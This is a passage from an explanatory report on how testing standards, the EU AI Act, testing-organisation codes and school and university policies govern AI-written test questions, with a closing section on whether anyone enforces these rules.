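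The 2014 edition gives less guidance on how much a company must know about its own tools. NCME's page mentions a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate the test. At the time, the worry was mainly about automatic essay scoring, and testing companies at least understood their own scoring programs. A company that drafts questions with someone else's chatbot may know little more about the model than its customers do.

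The associations are revising the 2014 *Standards*. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* announced the new committee in June 2024. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted the next edition to address AI and automation. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* scheduled a session on the foundational chapters for 10 April. In a second session, AERA and NCME invited comments on major changes to the chapters on test development, scoring and test takers' rights. The 2014 edition applies until a new one appears.

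The Standards are not a law. *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (Camara, 2014), a briefing with the same title as the book, explains that no legislation or court decision prompted them. But courts, including the US Supreme Court, and nearly all state testing programmes have cited them. American federal law requires states' school tests to be consistent with nationally recognised professional testing standards. A state that used unreviewed machine-written questions in those tests would therefore risk breaking the law, whereas a private company would mainly risk its reputation and contracts.

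### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The strictest duties, apart from outright bans, apply to "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, among other things. The Act's Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education:

- admitting people to schools or courses, or assigning them to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including to steer their learning
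- judging what level of education a person should receive
- monitoring students for cheating during tests

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing questions. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos (2025), in *Ethical AI for language assessment*, read the Act broadly and write that AI systems "for language testing" will count as high-risk. But their examples are evaluating learning outcomes, marking long answers and detecting malpractice, all of which match the list.

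The stronger argument is that question writing falls outside the second use, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose and a tool that only drafts questions does not evaluate students. Someone could still argue that a school evaluates learning by giving tests, so software that writes a test takes part in the evaluation. Even if a court accepted that broad reading, Article 6 exempts a listed system that does only preparatory work for an assessment and poses no significant risk. Drafting questions for a teacher to check fits that description fairly well. No court has yet decided the issue.

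A small change to the product can make its use high-risk. Using a tool to draft the osmosis question for Ms Varga is probably not high-risk. If the same tool also judges students' written explanations and decides who needs remedial lessons, its use is high-risk because it evaluates what they have learned and steers their learning. Article 6 has no exemption for a listed system that builds profiles of individual students, as many adaptive practice programs do.

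The law has a gap for multiple-choice questions. A program that marks answers by matching them to a key probably isn't AI in the Act's sense, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote. But if a model supplied the key, the model has in effect decided which students are right. An AI system that marks essays will have to meet strict requirements, but a whole class can lose a mark because a model wrongly gave B as the answer to the osmosis question, without any of those requirements applying.

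The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new date covers education (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act's other duties have their own start dates.

| Rule | Date | Does it affect question writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and AI literacy | Already in force, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* | Not directly |
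| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes, but the duty is the AI company's |
| High-risk duties in education | 2 December 2027 | Only if the system also does something on the list |

HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* reports that the same amendments give older systems the extra time. The marks are of little use to students because they are meant to help software recognise machine-made text, and they may be lost when a teacher copies a question into a quiz or prints it.

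The Act's other labelling rules don't apply to an ordinary test either. Companies must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. That would cover a student whom a chatbot quizzes directly, but not one who reads its questions on paper. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule doesn't cover a biology quiz, which isn't published to inform the public. The Act therefore allows teachers in the EU to give students a chatbot's questions without saying where they came from, so any duty to tell them has to come from a school's rules or from the ethical reasons for disclosure.

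### What the testing bodies promise

Testing organisations have written their own codes, which go further than the law. ETS's *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025) sets out five principles: fairness, privacy, transparency, educational integrity and continuous improvement. Duolingo published standards for responsible AI in 2023 under four headings: validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos, who work for Cambridge University Press and Assessment, propose ten principles for language tests, divided into 40 more specific considerations. The Center for Assessment, an American nonprofit that advises states, published *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026) for the officials who commission school tests.

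The table shows what each organisation asks for. The Duolingo column also draws on Burstein and LaFlair, and the ETS entry on human review describes the company's stated practice.

| | ETS | Duolingo | Cambridge | Center for Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | AI should support accurate conclusions about learners' skills | Evidence that questions measure the intended skill | Safeguards against inaccurate content | Expert review, then a trial with students |
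| Fairness | Representative data and regular checks for bias | Checks for bias and for differential item functioning (DIF) | Safeguards against biased or offensive content | The same standard as for human-written questions |
| Disclosure | Clear explanations of decisions that AI influences | Documentation of how the test uses AI | People should know when AI created the content | Vendors tell states where their models come from and how they are licensed |
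| Human review | Structured review of every machine draft | Review of machine-written questions | People involved at every stage | Experts who can reject a draft and work without the tool |
| Answerability | Monitoring and improvement after launch | Accountability as one of four standards | Written responsibilities and remedies | Terms that the state sets in its contracts |

The codes agree on most points, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because they share sources. Johnson draws on principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the associations behind the Standards, among others. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos built their list by comparing existing documents, including ETS's and Duolingo's. If all these organisations had overlooked a problem with machine-written questions, comparing their codes would not reveal it.

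Some of the promises also fit machine-written questions badly, because much of the thinking behind them concerns decisions about people. Johnson's example of unfairness is a scoring program that favours one group of students. Under Cambridge's principles, anyone affected by an automated decision should be able to ask a person to review it. A student who loses a mark because the answer key is wrong might not qualify, since a person chose the question and ordinary software marked it. Cambridge also wants users of AI systems to know when AI has created content, but a candidate who reads a machine-written question may not count as a user.

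Cambridge is more helpful on how much to disclose. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos write that auditors should get more detail than the public, because some details would make a test easier to attack. The makers of a secure exam could therefore show their prompts to an outside expert and tell candidates only that a model drafted some questions and how people checked them. But candidates would still have to trust the exam makers if the expert works for them.

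The Center for Assessment's paper is the most specific about writing questions, and it explains why states are tempted to use models. Creating and reviewing one question for America's national school assessment costs $3,700 on average, and some types cost more than $20,000. Lorié and Dadey warn that models do not reliably replace the expensive part of this work. In one study they cite, a model reviewing reading questions rated 18 percent of the bad ones as good. In another, a group of models missed 17 percent of the medical licensing questions that clinicians considered flawed.

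Their most useful idea is a test of whether human review is meaningful. They argue that the more a person depends on the AI system, the greater the threat to validity. A specialist who uses a model for sample questions depends on it very little, because she can recognise a bad draft and write a better one. By this measure, a biology teacher can meaningfully review a question on osmosis, but a history teacher who is covering the class for a week and has to trust the model's answer cannot. Many codes require only "a human in the loop", and both teachers would meet that requirement.

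### What schools and universities ask of teachers

Most official advice to schools came about because students were using chatbots. The 2023 guidance from UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, recommends a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in the classroom and calls for teacher training. Ohio law required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but the districts decide what goes into it.

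Some rules cover staff directly. The Department for Education in England lets teachers use AI to create teaching materials, but holds the person who produces a document, together with their school or college, responsible for its quality. New York City has a similar rule on accuracy. Northeastern University, where the student Ella Stapleton complained about her professor's ChatGPT notes, now has a policy that applies to both staff and students. According to Hill's report, it requires people to disclose their use of AI and to review the output for accuracy and appropriateness. A Northeastern lecturer who gave students an AI-written quiz without reading it or disclosing the use of AI would appear to break both requirements.

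Other universities ask for less. Kent State offers instructors a sentence on AI use for their syllabus, and the College for Creative Studies tells staff to review everything its quiz tool produces. If a lecturer follows only one rule, a review rule protects students better than a disclosure rule, because a correct answer key helps them more than a warning that the key may be wrong. But a disclosure rule is easier to enforce, because students can see whether a notice is missing but not whether a review took place.

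Officials have been much stricter about marking than about writing questions. New York's staff may not grade with AI, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. The EU's list of high-risk AI uses follows the same pattern. This strictness makes sense because marking is a judgement about one person, who deserves to have a person make it. But a wrong answer key affects everyone who takes the test, while a marking error usually affects one student. The wrong key is easier to notice, but only if somebody looks at the results.

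### Are rules for testing companies right for teachers?

Nearly all the detailed rules were written for large testing programmes, but most people who make a quiz with a chatbot are teachers working alone. Laura Hamilton of the RAND Corporation, who helped write the 2014 Standards, explained at Camara's briefing that teachers' own classroom tests face different requirements from commercial ones.

Lighter rules for teachers make sense because a single class is too small for a pretest, and documenting the origin of every question in a weekly quiz would take longer than writing the quiz by hand. But these reasons do not justify having no rules. Lorié and Dadey note that poor classroom tests can also affect course grades and decisions about teaching. Even small quizzes can together determine a final grade that a university will later look at.

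Teachers have professional codes for assessment. The Illinois State Board of Education (ISBE) refers its readers to the *Classroom Assessment Standards for PreK-12 Teachers*, a set of guidelines for fair judgement in the classroom. Buros' *Standards for Teacher Competence in Educational Assessment of Students*, from 1990, contains seven standards. Neither code was written with chatbots in mind, but the 1990 code says that teachers need "sufficient time and resources", as well as skill, to assess students professionally. Most AI policies miss this point. A school that tells teachers to check every machine-written question but gives them no time to do it follows only half of that principle.

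Teachers can also use the Standards without the paperwork. To apply Standard 12.4, a teacher can take a minute to check whether any question on the quiz needs something they haven't taught. To apply Standard 3.2, they can check whether a student who knows the biology could still get a question wrong because of its wording. A department would get more from the Standards by putting these two checks at the top of its quiz template than by sending every teacher the whole book.

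### Does anyone enforce the rules?

There is little evidence of enforcement so far. The three associations behind the Standards do not inspect tests or fine their makers. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the labelling or high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the labelling duty began only on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for older ones, and the high-risk duties for education do not start until 2 December 2027.

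Courts can enforce some of the same principles without mentioning AI. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), an American federal appeals court ruled that Florida could not deny students a diploma because of a test that might cover material their schools had not taught. Florida could use the test later, after it showed that its schools taught the material. The same reasoning would apply if a chatbot had written the questions, and students would have a stronger case if the state had no record of how it matched the questions to the curriculum.

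Such cases are rare because they take years and need a test important enough to sue over, which a weekly quiz is not. Even for large tests, pressure on test makers has tended to come from outside the codes. California changed its rules for the bar exam after the exam failed publicly and the legislature ordered an audit, and India's testing agency repeated three papers after candidates protested.

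Contracts may be more practical. Lorié and Dadey point out that states will mostly settle the use of AI through their calls for bids and later contract changes. A state can require human review, a trial with students and a record of the model used, and refuse to pay for questions that lack them. These requirements have to cover every supplier, though, since California's bar exam had such a contract with one company but its ChatGPT questions came from another. School districts could do the same when they buy quiz software, for example by requiring it to hide the answer key until the teacher has answered the question.

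A teacher with a free chatbot faces no comparable pressure. Most teachers in the Ipsos poll said their school had no formal policy on teachers' use of AI. Schools that do have a policy could ask a few teachers each term to show how they checked a quiz. A head of department who already reviews exam papers before students sit them could do this at the same time, and would find out whether teachers have time to follow the policy.
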